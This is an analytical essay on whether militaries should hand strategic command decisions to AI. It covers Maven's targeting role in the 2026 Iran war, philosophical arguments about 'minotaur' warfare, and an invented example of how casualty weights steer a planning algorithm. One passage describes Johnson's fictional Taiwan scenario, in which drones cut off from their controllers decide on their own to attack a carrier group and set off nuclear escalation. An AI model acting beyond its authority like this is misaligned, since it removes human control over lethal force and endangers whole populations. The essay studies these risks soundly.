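# Algorithms in military command: delegating lethal strategic decisions to machines

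## What a commander decides and what machines already do

Military command is the authority to decide what armed forces do, and therefore which people face death or injury and for what purpose. States give it to generals and admirals. In recent years several armed forces have also used software to find targets, propose weapons and, in some militaries, suggest whole plans to the officer in charge. An AI commander is a system whose choices direct what forces do in practice, whether or not a person formally approves them. Some writers argue that letting such a system decide whom to risk would raise much the same ethical questions for a state as leaving the choice to a general. Assessing that comparison requires knowing what a general does and how much of that work machines already do.

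### The general's job

Dwight Eisenhower's command of the Allied invasion of Normandy in June 1944 illustrates every part of a commander's job. Roosevelt and Churchill had decided to invade France, and their chiefs of staff directed Eisenhower to enter the continent and destroy Germany's armed forces. He largely chose how to achieve that aim by selecting among courses of action, which are candidate plans that specify which forces do what, where and when. Planners had compared landing near Calais with landing in Normandy, where the crossing was longer but the defences were weaker. Eisenhower kept the Normandy plan and widened the assault from three divisions to five.

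He also had to accept losses. His air commander, Trafford Leigh-Mallory, warned him days beforehand that the Americans could lose half their paratroops or more in the airborne landings. Eisenhower sent them anyway because he thought the landing on the westernmost beach would fail without them. The losses were far lower than Leigh-Mallory had forecast.

Eisenhower reported to the chiefs of staff throughout, and his superiors could have removed him. Harry Truman removed Douglas MacArthur in April 1951, after MacArthur publicly opposed the president's policy of keeping the Korean War limited. A general also answers for the result. Before the landing, Eisenhower wrote a note taking all the blame himself, to be released if the landing failed.

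Armies sort decisions into levels. A tactical decision concerns how to win one engagement. Officers on Omaha Beach made a tactical decision when they led their men up the bluffs because the Germans held the roads off the beach. An operational decision concerns how to fit engagements together into a campaign, such as the decision to seize the port of Cherbourg early so that supplies could come in. A strategic decision concerns whether to fight, for what aim, or at what level of violence or cost in lives. Roosevelt and Churchill made a strategic decision when they agreed to defeat Germany before Japan.

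The levels do not correspond exactly to ranks. Eisenhower had no say in whether to fight Germany, but he accepted a forecast loss of thousands of paratroops, and a decision about how many lives to risk is strategic. A machine could likewise make strategic decisions without having any say in whether to go to war.

### From advice to delegation

Suppose a corps, a force of tens of thousands of soldiers, has to cross a river, and its staff has software to help. At the lowest degree of delegation, the software informs. It shows where the enemy's guns are and which bridges can bear tanks, and the general makes the plan. Software that recommends ranks several crossing points, perhaps with a casualty estimate for each, and the general picks one. A system that acts unless stopped sends the orders for its top-ranked plan after, say, ten minutes, and the general can only cancel the plan before then.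 A system that acts alone sends the orders at once, and the general learns of them afterwards.

Military writers often describe the same steps by the person's place in the "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop must approve before anything happens, as when software only informs or recommends. A person on the loop watches a system that will act by itself, and can interrupt it. When people are out of the loop, the system acts before anyone can intervene. Decision-support systems analyse information or recommend actions while a person formally makes the decision, and nearly every system that armed forces acknowledge using in command is of this type.

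Automation has gone further in weapons than in command. A missile-defence system may fire automatically because no human could react in time, as InDepthNews' *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* explains, and drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the operator's link, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). These are tactical choices made within a plan that someone else drew up. The British government has at times used a much more demanding definition of autonomy, which Enemark quotes in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to a parliamentary committee. Under that definition, an autonomous system can understand "higher-level intent and direction" and decide a course of action without depending on human oversight. An army asks something close to this of a general whose superiors are out of reach. Enemark took the definition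 to cover only some highly sophisticated AI that might emerge in the future.

Whether a machine only recommends or effectively acts depends on what the person does with its recommendation. If an officer approves every plan that the software ranks first, replacing that officer with another who does the same would not change the army's orders, but installing software that ranks plans differently would. The officer's signature adds only a delay. In practice the machine decides, so it is an AI commander by the definition above, even if it is officially a decision-support system.

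A long record of acceptance does not prove this by itself, since an officer may check each plan with care and agree each time because the plan was good. The test is whether the officer would have rejected a bad plan, which takes time and some information that did not come from the same software. An officer who turns down two plans out of three has made a real choice, but only among the plans that the software produced. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which monitors compliance with the laws of war, warned the UN Security Council about this slide from advice to decision in September 2025. The ICRC said in *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight* that the speed and scale of decision-support systems, made worse by people's tendency to defer to machines, might lead to "simple rubber-stamping by the human user".

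### Maven and the war with Iran

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for command and control. It began in April 2017 as a Pentagon project to apply machine learning (software that picks up patterns from examples) to drone footage. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over. According to Palantir, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven now draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition software outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. Another component, the AI Asset Tasking Recommender, proposes which weapon to send against each target.

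Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directs the US agency for satellite intelligence, said in March 2026 that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Using Maven, roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people divided 1,000 recommendations an hour among themselves, each recommendation would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's attention. That would leave little time for checking, though the calculation combines the system's stated capacity with one corps's staffing and doesn't describe any real headquarters.

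During the war with Iran, from February to April 2026, officials made the first detailed statements about the use of such tools in a large campaign. US forces struck more than 2,000 targets in the opening days, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Later in March the count passed 5,500. In a video reported by DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours and sometimes days. He said humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot and when. On 16 April he repeated at the Pentagon that "Humans are always in the loop in this process", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Cooper did not name the tools, but Arms Control Today (2026)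 identifies Maven as one that helped pick targets in Iran.

Cooper's assurance deserves to be taken seriously because it is a public commitment by the officer in charge, but it covers only the decision to fire. He did not say who or what drew up the list from which people chose. His statements also omit how long officers spent on each target and what share of recommendations they rejected. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether officers weighed each recommendation or approved it out of habit. The United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike that hit a girls' school in Minab, according to Arab News. Palantir similarly maintains that its software does not make decisions on lethal force and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian report based on Reuters.

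Maven has spread since the war. It had more than 20,000 active users in March, and in September a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In a memo of 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a "program of record", a status that brings stable funding over several years. According to tportal, he believes AI-supported decision-making should be a cornerstone of American strategy.

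The kind of work Maven does matters more here than headcount. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has said that Maven is moving beyond intelligence into force disposition, meaning where units are placed, and into modelling and simulation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Deciding where to put units is much closer to Eisenhower's job than spotting a truck in a photograph. Whitworth said that by June Maven would begin sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", according to press coverage reproduced by SoylentNews. If that plan went ahead, an officer checking a recommendation might find that the evidence for it had also come from a machine.

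Other tools play a larger part in planning. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) describes software built from agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps without a person prompting each one. Arms Control Today reports that some militaries use decision-support systems to recommend courses of action to combat commanders. This is the documented use closest to command itself, but the evidence is thin because the report omits which militaries use the systems and how often commanders follow the advice.

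### Plans at the end of 2026

A four-star officer will lead the planned US Autonomous Warfare Command, and nothing in the announcement puts a machine in command, although the name could suggest otherwise. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026. It is meant to build and provide robotic and autonomous systems for the whole US military, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Hegseth wants to try the systems out in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

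The command does not exist yet either. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial working capability. Congress must authorise a new command of this type, and the title of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* indicates that support there is uncertain (the NDAA is the annual defence bill). Without new legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

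Britain has debated the human role more openly. In June 2026 Semafor reported that defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official had told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". But Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* that Britain had strict rules on autonomous weapons and would stick to them. Those rules, which date from 2022, permit AI in weapons but require "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase loose enough to allow many arrangements. The policy has remained in place under a new prime minister. In a later parliamentary answer, the defence minister Luke Pollard said that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must have human involvement, according to UA.News'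 *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

Dropping the requirement for weapons would not put an algorithm in charge of a general, but the debate still bears on command because the British government treats targeting as a command process. The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) describes it that way and calls it "the core of military activity". According to POST, the UK Parliament's research office, the Digital Targeting Web is a planned set of linked systems meant to help forces make and carry out targeting decisions faster, with the first parts due in 2026. POST compares it with DELTA, a Ukrainian system that supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, by the Ukrainian government's count. Britain's investment plan gives over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom's Military AI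 Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). The official's argument about adversaries would apply equally to a general who takes a day to make a plan that an enemy's software produces in a minute.

No state is known to have put an algorithm in formal command of its forces. The documented uses are finding and classifying targets, matching weapons to them, suggesting courses of action and, in some drones, choosing a target in flight. Secret programmes may exist. A state could also hand over command in practice, without formally appointing an algorithm, by letting human approval of its recommendations become routine, and this would be hard to see from outside.

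UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, credited AI with improving the speed and quality of command decisions and said it could improve compliance with the laws of war. A year later, on 20 October 2026, its head, Robin Geiss, warned that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in military affairs, and that the margin for human judgement was narrowing even in the nuclear domain, dpa-AFX reported. He gave no measurement of the trend. In Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, he said AI is entering so many tasks, from early warning to reconnaissance, that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

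## The argument that an AI commander is like an appointed general

Geiss fears that people will lose control of war one task at a time. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect armies to give up much of that control for good reasons, because machines will come to direct troops better than officers can. They find the prospect troubling, but conclude that a machine's command over soldiers is not very different morally from a human's.

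### Centaurs and minotaurs

Their title answers Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who uses the centaur as an image for teams of people and machines. A centaur has a man's head and torso on a horse's body. In these teams the human judges, and the machines supply speed, sensors and strength. His example is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. It can find and hit targets by itself, but a person must authorise each engagement, to lower the risk of hitting friendly forces.

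Sparrow and Henschke use the name "minotaur", after the monster with a man's body and a bull's head, for teams in which AI picks the targets and sets the goals while people load the guns, drive the trucks and clear the buildings. They think armies will end up with such teams because software is improving faster than robots, and most robots still fail in mud, snow and forest. Their main civilian example is Amazon's warehouses, where algorithms decide what must be shipped and how, and handheld devices show workers what to fetch. The goods have no assigned shelves, so the workers could not find them without the devices.

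They imagine the last stage of this development as a force of humans and robots under an AI that does a general's job. In 2023 they wrote that this was not yet feasible. They noted that AI already tended to excel at wargames (simulated conflicts in which people or programs make each side's decisions), but the simulations represented real weapons, units and terrain too poorly for the skill to carry over to real war.

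In *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs*, a podcast debate between Scharre and Sparrow (2023), Sparrow suggested that the centaur model is popular because it reassures officers that they will keep the work they value most and leave the drudgery to robots. The two men's views are closer than the title suggests, since Scharre doesn't rule out machines that command well. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, he said that AI could become better than humans at command and control and could change the strategy and psychology of war.

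Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, reject the whole forecast. They argue that war demands abductive reasoning, which means working out the best explanation of incomplete evidence. Machine learning is inductive, meaning that it generalises from past examples, and they do not think more data will make it abductive. If they are right, the ethical comparison hardly matters, since no state should appoint an incompetent general, human or machine. But they are claiming that learning from examples can never produce abductive reasoning, and a program that reliably made sense of new situations in war would refute that claim, however it was trained.

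### The argument step by step

Sparrow and Henschke do not number their steps, but their argument runs roughly like this:

1. For the foreseeable future, AI will do the mental work of war better than robots do the physical work.
2. Armies in which AI directs people will therefore tend to beat armies in which people direct machines.
3. As battle gets faster, machine direction will help prevent friendly-fire deaths.
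4. It will also reduce the danger to soldiers, whom commanders and society have a duty not to expose to unnecessary risk, by finding and ranking targets before the enemy can shoot.
5. A state that fights for a just cause has strong moral reasons to field as powerful a force as possible.
6. Saving soldiers' lives and winning just wars together make a strong moral case for putting soldiers under an AI's direction.
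7. Critics will object that this treats soldiers as mere means and subjects them to arbitrary power.
8. Human generals already do both, at least some of the time, and most people accept human command.
9. So neither objection clearly separates an AI commander from a general.

The friendly-fire reason is a prediction, and C-RAM is an awkward case for it because the US military keeps a person in the loop there to protect its own side. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that this person seldom overrules the machine, which would make C-RAM a minotaur already. They may be right, but that would show only that the human check adds little safety, not that removing it would save anyone.

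Their argument about risk to soldiers is better. Suppose that, over many realistic exercises, the software that ranks river crossings for a corps had chosen crossings that led to a third fewer casualties than the staff's choices. A general who ignored it would owe the families of the dead an explanation. But none of the three reasons concerns civilians on the other side, and an army can often protect its soldiers by shelling a town from a distance instead of sending infantry into it. How a machine should weigh soldiers' deaths against civilians' deaths depends on the objective people give it.

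The appeal to a just cause helps only the side whose cause is just, and governments on both sides usually claim theirs is. Sparrow and Henschke expect that once both armies have AI commanders, the quality of the AI may decide who wins, and the side with the better AI may not be the one with the just cause.

### Mere means, arbitrary power and rank

An AI general might use people as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more powerful robot. Sparrow and Henschke find two worries in this example. The first is that the machine would waste lives, and they think evidence of battles won and soldiers saved should eventually settle that. The second is that human lives should not be at stake in a machine's decisions at all, however good the decisions are, so no record of success could answer it. They give three versions of this second worry.

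Immanuel Kant held that people have free will and that others must never treat them solely as tools. It is hard to see how a machine could show a soldier that kind of respect.

Another version of the argument comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree when they live at the mercy of someone powerful, even someone kind. In this tradition, laws are compatible with freedom when they result from public deliberation that tracks citizens' interests, and power not constrained by such deliberation is arbitrary. A machine cannot take part in giving and asking for reasons, so its power over soldiers looks arbitrary however well it chooses.

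The third, expressive objection is that putting humans under a machine's command seems to imply that machines are more important than humans, or at least better.

Sparrow and Henschke reply to the Kantian and republican objections by pointing to human command. Soldiers consent to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and they are arguably subject to the arbitrary power of their superiors. A good commander tries to give orders that the troops could accept given their own interests, but military necessity sometimes rules that out. Eisenhower's decision to send in the paratroops despite Leigh-Mallory's warning is a fair example.

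They accept that this argument does not answer the expressive objection or remove the stubborn sense that something is wrong with giving machines the authority to send people to their deaths. Nor does it settle whom grieving parents may blame. They expect the law to settle that by holding a human higher up the chain of command responsible. They think a full verdict would have to resolve a conflict between Kantian intuitions and consequentialist ones, which judge an arrangement by its results.

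*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) also stresses continuity. It treats the dilemmas of military AI as an intensification of an old trend, in which artillery, strategic bombing and long-range missiles moved those who use force ever further from those who suffer it. This history supports autonomous weapons better than it supports AI commanders, because artillery put the gunner miles from the target but an officer still gave the order. MacIntosh (2014) goes much further than Sparrow and Henschke and defends automating both war and law enforcement, partly on the grounds that designers can build machines without human biases.

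### Volunteers, conscripts and civilians

Even for volunteers, the appeal to consent needs further support. A soldier who enlisted in 2015 agreed to obey officers, and probably nobody mentioned software. But soldiers do not usually choose their commanders. American troops in Normandy in the summer of 1944 fought under a British general, Bernard Montgomery, who led the Allied ground forces, and nobody asked for their consent. Enlistment seems to be an agreement to serve under whomever the state lawfully appoints. It is unclear whether that agreement covers a machine, though an army could settle the question for new recruits by including machine command in the contract.

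Many of those Americans were draftees, who served because the law compelled them, so the argument from consent doesn't cover them. Sparrow and Henschke could still answer that human generals send conscripts to their deaths as well. That is true, but it replaces the argument from consent with the weaker claim that an AI commander is no worse than an existing practice, which itself needs a defence. The usual defence is that citizens owe each other a share in the common defence, and that a legitimate government may decide how to divide the burden. A government can make that case for an AI commander only if it keeps control of what the machine does with the people it has drafted. If no official can explain why the software sent a conscript battalion to one hill and not another, the government has lost part of its justification for drafting the battalion.

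Civilians consent to neither a human general nor an AI commander. The laws of war protect them mainly through proportionality, the rule that forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. For civilians, the comparison with a general therefore has to depend on whether the machine can obey such rules, and the consent soldiers give by enlisting is irrelevant to that.

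Civilians may also react differently to an AI commander than to a human general. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a discussion about a year after the article, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke considered how people would respond to an invading army that they believed an AI was directing. Henschke expected very high distrust even if the army obeyed every law of war. Sparrow imagined a soldier at a checkpoint who can explain his presence only by saying that a computer sent him. But Sparrow also thought that better targeting could win people over by reducing civilian deaths, and Henschke allowed that distrust might fade as AI became familiar. These informed guesses bear on whether an AI commander could win a war among civilians, and less directly on whether appointing one would wrong them.

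### How arbitrary a general's power is

Generals are more accountable than the reply to the republican objection suggests. Power is arbitrary, in the republican sense, when nothing makes its holder track the interests of the people under it. A general can send a battalion to its death on a bad hunch, but Truman could dismiss MacArthur, courts martial can try officers, and soldiers may refuse plainly criminal orders. An AI commander could work inside or outside controls of this kind, and being software does not determine which.

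The point about giving reasons is harder to answer. The paratroops of 1944 did not need to know why their drop zones mattered, because officers above them knew and could defend the plan to the chiefs of staff or a later inquiry. An article in War on the Rocks describes commanders who become the agents of an AI's "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies". In that case, nobody at any level may know the reason for the order. Sparrow similarly said in the later discussion that a computer cannot explain to a relative why a son has come home in a body bag. Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, would authorise for combat those systems that clearly explain the reasoning for their actions. The republican objection would apply much less to an AI commander that met this standard than to an opaque one with an equally good record.

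Sparrow and Henschke leave only the expressive objection unrefuted, and it is weaker than it first looks. When two aircraft are about to collide, an onboard warning system tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, and airline pilots must normally follow it even if an air-traffic controller tells them otherwise. Nobody concludes that the system ranks above the pilots. However, the system protects the people it instructs, while a commander may have to sacrifice some soldiers for the sake of others, so if the objection has force, it is in those cases.

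The meaning of an arrangement also depends on how people interpret it, and that can change. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, said that he and Sparrow found in their research that training can lead cadets to trust and support minotaur warfare. Sparrow was wary of treating such shifts as progress. He said that people who grow up with a technology may understand it better than their elders did, or may have stopped noticing what they lost because of it. Henschke added that trusting something is different from having good grounds to trust it. If a generation of officers were at ease with AI commanders, the arrangement would no longer offend them, but it could still be an insult that they had learned to overlook.

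### Orders and killing

Sparrow and Henschke also connect AI command to the older debate about autonomous weapons. If it is wrong to let machines tell people what to do, they write, it is hard to see how letting machines kill people could be permissible. The thought is that death is much worse than taking orders. Anyone who accepts this claim must either drop the objection to AI commanders or oppose weapons that choose their own human targets, which would be inconvenient for many armies.

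Whether the claim holds depends on why one objects to machine command. Kant's principle and the expressive objection both appeal to a worth that every person has, enemies included. If being ordered forward by a machine insults a soldier, being shot by one surely insults an enemy soldier. But the claim fails for objections based on what armies owe only to their own troops. A captain may not send his own soldiers to die for nothing, for example, though he may ambush the enemy's. Someone who believes that command requires loyalty between leader and led, or a leader who could in principle share the danger, can consistently reject AI commanders and accept an autonomous weapon that attacks enemy tank crews, because nobody expects the weapon to be loyal to its targets.

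A general staff that already uses autonomous weapons might reason that if machines may kill, they may certainly command. That inference fails if any objection applies to machine command but not to machine killing, and the loyalty objection is one. The premise that machines may kill is also disputed. Sparrow argued in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the moral foundations for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves are weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but strong enough to demand a ban. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that critics have had trouble explaining why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a combatant. Even if states agreed to ban machine killing, the ban would not settle whether machines may give orders.

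### Commanders nobody appointed

Sparrow and Henschke presume that civilian leaders would still set the war aims for an AI general. This sounds like the arrangement Eisenhower worked under. It gives civilian leaders less control than it seems to, because a good deal of strategy is made after they set the aims.

Roff (2014), in *The Strategic Robot Problem*, drew attention to how armed forces generate military objectives and then identify potential targets. Suppose a government tells its forces to cut off an enemy's supplies. The planners could destroy rail bridges, fuel depots, or a port that also feeds a city of a million people, and these choices would lead to very different wars. Roff argues that producing the target list is therefore inherently strategic, and that handing it to a machine undermines existing command structures and makes the humans redundant. If Roff is right, Cooper's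 silence about who or what drew up the target list in Iran matters more than his promise about the final decision to shoot.

Roff's argument does not by itself distinguish machines from generals. Eisenhower also received a broad directive and turned it into specific choices of beaches, divisions and dates, and the command structure survived because he belonged to it and answered to his superiors. Roff presents the problem as a reason for caution, which seems most justified where superiors cannot question the software as they would a general.

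James Johnson worries that an AI could become a commander without anyone appointing it. He named this worry in *The AI Commander Problem* (Johnson, 2023) and summarised it in an essay for the European Leadership Network. Militaries automate parts of the cycle of observing, deciding and acting to gain speed, and the AI in effect becomes a strategic actor, perhaps without anyone intending it. He illustrates this with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2027. Chinese drones lose contact with their controllers and decide by themselves to attack an American carrier group. The United States bombs a Chinese naval base in return. China then strikes American bases in Japan and Guam and sets off a nuclear explosion high above the sea off Hawaii. The scenario shows how a machine with only a local, tactical job could make a choice about whether two countries fight, though it is not evidence that events would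 go this way.

A state appoints a general on a known date, to a post with written limits, whereas Johnson's AI commander acquires its power gradually, with no date of appointment. Sparrow and Henschke predict a similar drift, in which an AI's advice comes to carry the force of orders, partly because people over-trust machines that are usually right. Their comparison with human command therefore fits only the case in which a state knowingly puts soldiers under a machine, because when a machine gains power gradually, nobody asks at any point whether it is fit for the job.

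Johnson's own answer has shifted somewhat. In the essay he wrote that machines could not reliably complement people in command and control, let alone replace them, and he recommended thorough testing and tight limits on AI's authority. In his book *The AI Commander*, Johnson (2024) rejects a simple choice between human and machine but doubts that combining them is a cure-all. One of the book's central questions is whether AI-enabled weapons that make strategic decisions would come to own those decisions. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson (2026) is more willing to work with the technology. He wants designers to build ethical considerations into decision-support systems, with mandatory overrides and training for particular contexts, so that they support human judgement without replacing it.

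### Acting for the right reasons

Many objections to military AI depend on defects that engineers might fix. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a commentary on the philosophical debate, calls such objections contingent. For example, the objection that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers would not apply to a machine that could. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offered two objections meant to hold even if the engineering improved.

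The first objection is that no one can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. The objection was made about weapons that could not play chess or hold a conversation, and nobody has to write out the rules for a system that learns from examples. Such a system may still not acquire moral judgement, but the lack of a complete rulebook no longer proves that it can't.

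Their second objection applies even if the machine behaves perfectly. A soldier might feel nothing for other people but obey the laws of war to the letter. He would never harm a civilian, but he would give no weight to the fact that civilians are people. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him to war, and more uneasy about a government with a policy of recruiting thousands like him. Purves and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons are in the same position because they cannot act for moral reasons. They connect this to the just-war requirement, found in Augustine, that people fight with the right intention.

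The objection is somewhat weaker when applied to command. If a general kept casualties low only because heavy losses would end his career, few governments would dismiss him for his poor motives while his record was good. States choose generals mainly for what they can do, and rely on superiors and courts to contain bad motives. Consistent with this, Purves and colleagues hold that the lack of right reasons always counts against using the machine, but could be outweighed if its moral results were significantly better than those of human soldiers. One of the three, Bradley Strawser, had argued in 2010 that commanders must not order their troops to take lethal risks that gain nothing, and Sparrow and Henschke cite that work for their own claim about protecting soldiers. The two positions are compatible, because a state could owe it to its soldiers to use the machine even though its lack of right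 reasons still counted against using it.

Writers also disagree about how far machines could come to respond to reasons. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it properly, since it will sometimes make mistakes. A commander that changed its plans after people blamed it for needless deaths would at least be responding to a moral reason in its behaviour. Purves and colleagues would also require that the deaths matter to it. *AI and the future of IR* accepts that formal organisations as well as individuals can bear duties, so lacking a human mind does not disqualify a machine. But it finds that machines currently lack the "reflexive autonomy" that moral agency requires, which is roughly the capacity to reflect on one's own purposes and revise them. A general has that capacity even when he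 acts for bad reasons, and his superiors can appeal to it.

### Practical wisdom

In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, focus on the officers who use the machine rather than the machine itself. They start from Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and to choose well. Aristotle thought that people acquire it only by practice, as they become brave by doing brave things. Officers who keep accepting a machine's recommendations practise deference instead. Ringquist and Thompson call the result moral deskilling, and they think it can happen even when the machine's decisions are better than the officers' own. They also use Aristotle's notion of weakness of will to describe the temptation, under time pressure, to take the quick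 and technically correct answer.

Appointing a general helps train future commanders, and this seems to be a real difference from delegating to an AI, even an excellent one. Anyone who delegates a task loses practice at it. But when Roosevelt left the choice of landing beaches to Eisenhower, Eisenhower and the younger officers on his staff got the practice, and armies find their next generals among such people. An army that leaves its planning to software trains nobody by doing so. After twenty years, it might have no one fit to replace the AI commander or to notice that it had started to plan badly.

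Ringquist and Thompson argue from Aristotle and do not measure officers' judgement, so nobody can tell from their work how much relying on AI weakens it. They leave open whether the officers who used AI targeting systems in Gaza lost any judgement. They do not oppose the technology, which they compare to a trusted staff officer. But a commander who rejects a better plan to stay in practice may get soldiers killed, the unnecessary risk that Sparrow and Henschke say commanders must avoid. Ringquist and Thompson propose training staffs to plan both with AI and without it. If that is enough, officers can do much of their practising in exercises, where mistakes do less harm.

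### What trust in a general rests on

A state that leaves soldiers' lives in a general's hands relies on more than the general's character or the soldiers' consent. Its trust rests on six conditions:

1. Political leaders have given the general a clear aim.
2. The general is competent, and usually finds plans that achieve the aim without wasting lives.
3. The general can judge how an opponent will react, including when an attack would provoke a wider war.
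4. Superiors supervise the general closely enough to step in before a bad decision takes effect.
5. Someone answers for the decision afterwards, and can suffer for it if it was criminal or reckless.
6. Those who handed over the command had lawful authority to do so.

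## What "minimise casualties" tells a machine to do

The first condition for trusting a general with soldiers' lives is that political leaders have given him a clear aim. As an aim for a machine, "minimise casualties" is less clear than it sounds. Taken literally, it means an army should never attack, because an army that stays in its trenches may lose nobody that day. Anyone who gives the order probably means "win, and get as few people killed as possible", but that still leaves open whose deaths count, how much each one counts, over what period to count them, and how likely victory has to be.

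### The objective as a formula

To make software follow the order, someone has to turn it into a calculation. A natural version is:

Choose the plan a that minimises Σᵢ wᵢ × E[Cᵢ | a], subject to P(success | a) ≥ p.

Here a is a candidate plan, and i is a group of people, such as the army's own soldiers, enemy soldiers or civilians. Cᵢ is the number of casualties in group i over the period the planner has chosen. E[Cᵢ | a] is the expected number under plan a, which is the average over the plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The weight wᵢ is how much one casualty in group i counts, and Σᵢ sums the results over all groups. P(success | a) is the probability that plan a achieves the mission, and p is the lowest probability that whoever gives the order will accept.

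Software can try to estimate the casualties and the chance of success, but battlefield data can't determine the weights, the period or p, because those depend on what people think matters. Leaving a group out of the sum is also a choice, since it gives the group a weight of zero.

In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (2021), three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung, divide the work between machines and people in roughly the same way. They split a decision into four steps: listing the alternatives, defining the possible results, estimating how likely each result is, and judging what each result is worth. They would give machines the first three, with occasional human help, partly because people are bad at combining probabilities. They would leave the fourth to people because it "puts a price on life". But the second step also involves a value judgment,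 since someone who lists only the army's own losses and the enemy's as possible results has given civilians no weight before anyone reaches the fourth step.

### An invented example

Suppose an army wants to capture a town that the enemy holds. All the numbers here are invented, and they are expected deaths.

| Plan | Own soldiers | Civilians | Enemy soldiers | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
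| Bombardment | 10 | 60 | 200 | 0.9 |
| Infantry assault | 80 | 15 | 150 | 0.8 |
| No attack (deaths now) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With p at 0.8, both attacks qualify, and the choice between them depends only on whose deaths the machine counts. If it counts only its own side's soldiers, it chooses bombardment, because 10 of them would die, compared with 80 in the assault. If it counts everyone equally, it chooses the assault, because 245 people would die, compared with 270 in the bombardment.

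Many people would leave enemy soldiers out and count the army's own soldiers and the civilians. Give a soldier a weight of 1 and a civilian a weight of w. Bombardment then costs 10 + 60w and the assault costs 80 + 15w. The two are equal when 45w = 70, so w is about 1.56. A machine that treats a civilian as worth one soldier will bombard the town, and a machine that treats a civilian as worth two will send in the infantry. (Some planners might even give enemy deaths a negative weight, as if each were a gain, which brings in the trouble with body counts as a measure of success.)

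The minimum chance of success, p, matters as much as the weights. Setting p at 0.85 rules out the assault, whatever weight civilian casualties are given. At 0.95, no plan qualifies. At zero, the machine recommends not attacking under any positive weights, because not attacking has a weighted casualty total of zero, lower than that of any attack. Whoever sets p is therefore partly deciding whether to fight, which is a strategic decision even if p looks like a technical setting.

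A planner could instead drop p and count the deaths that failure would cause. Suppose that failing to take the town leads to 500 later deaths, perhaps because the enemy goes on to shell a city from it. Bombardment fails one time in ten, so this adds 50 expected deaths to its total, and it adds 100 to the assault's. If civilians and the army's own soldiers count equally, the totals are 120 for bombardment, 195 for the assault and 500 for no attack. Not attacking is the best plan when the machine counts only today's deaths, but bombardment becomes better once failure would lead to more than about 78 later deaths.

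The later deaths can also overturn the result about civilians. If all 500 would be civilians, the weighted total is 10 + 110w for bombardment and 80 + 115w for the assault, so bombardment has the lower total at every weight. A government that cared a great deal about civilians would then shell them because of a forecast about what happens after a failed attack. That forecast is probably the least reliable number in the calculation, and anyone who already wants the attack has a reason to make it large.

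### What the average hides

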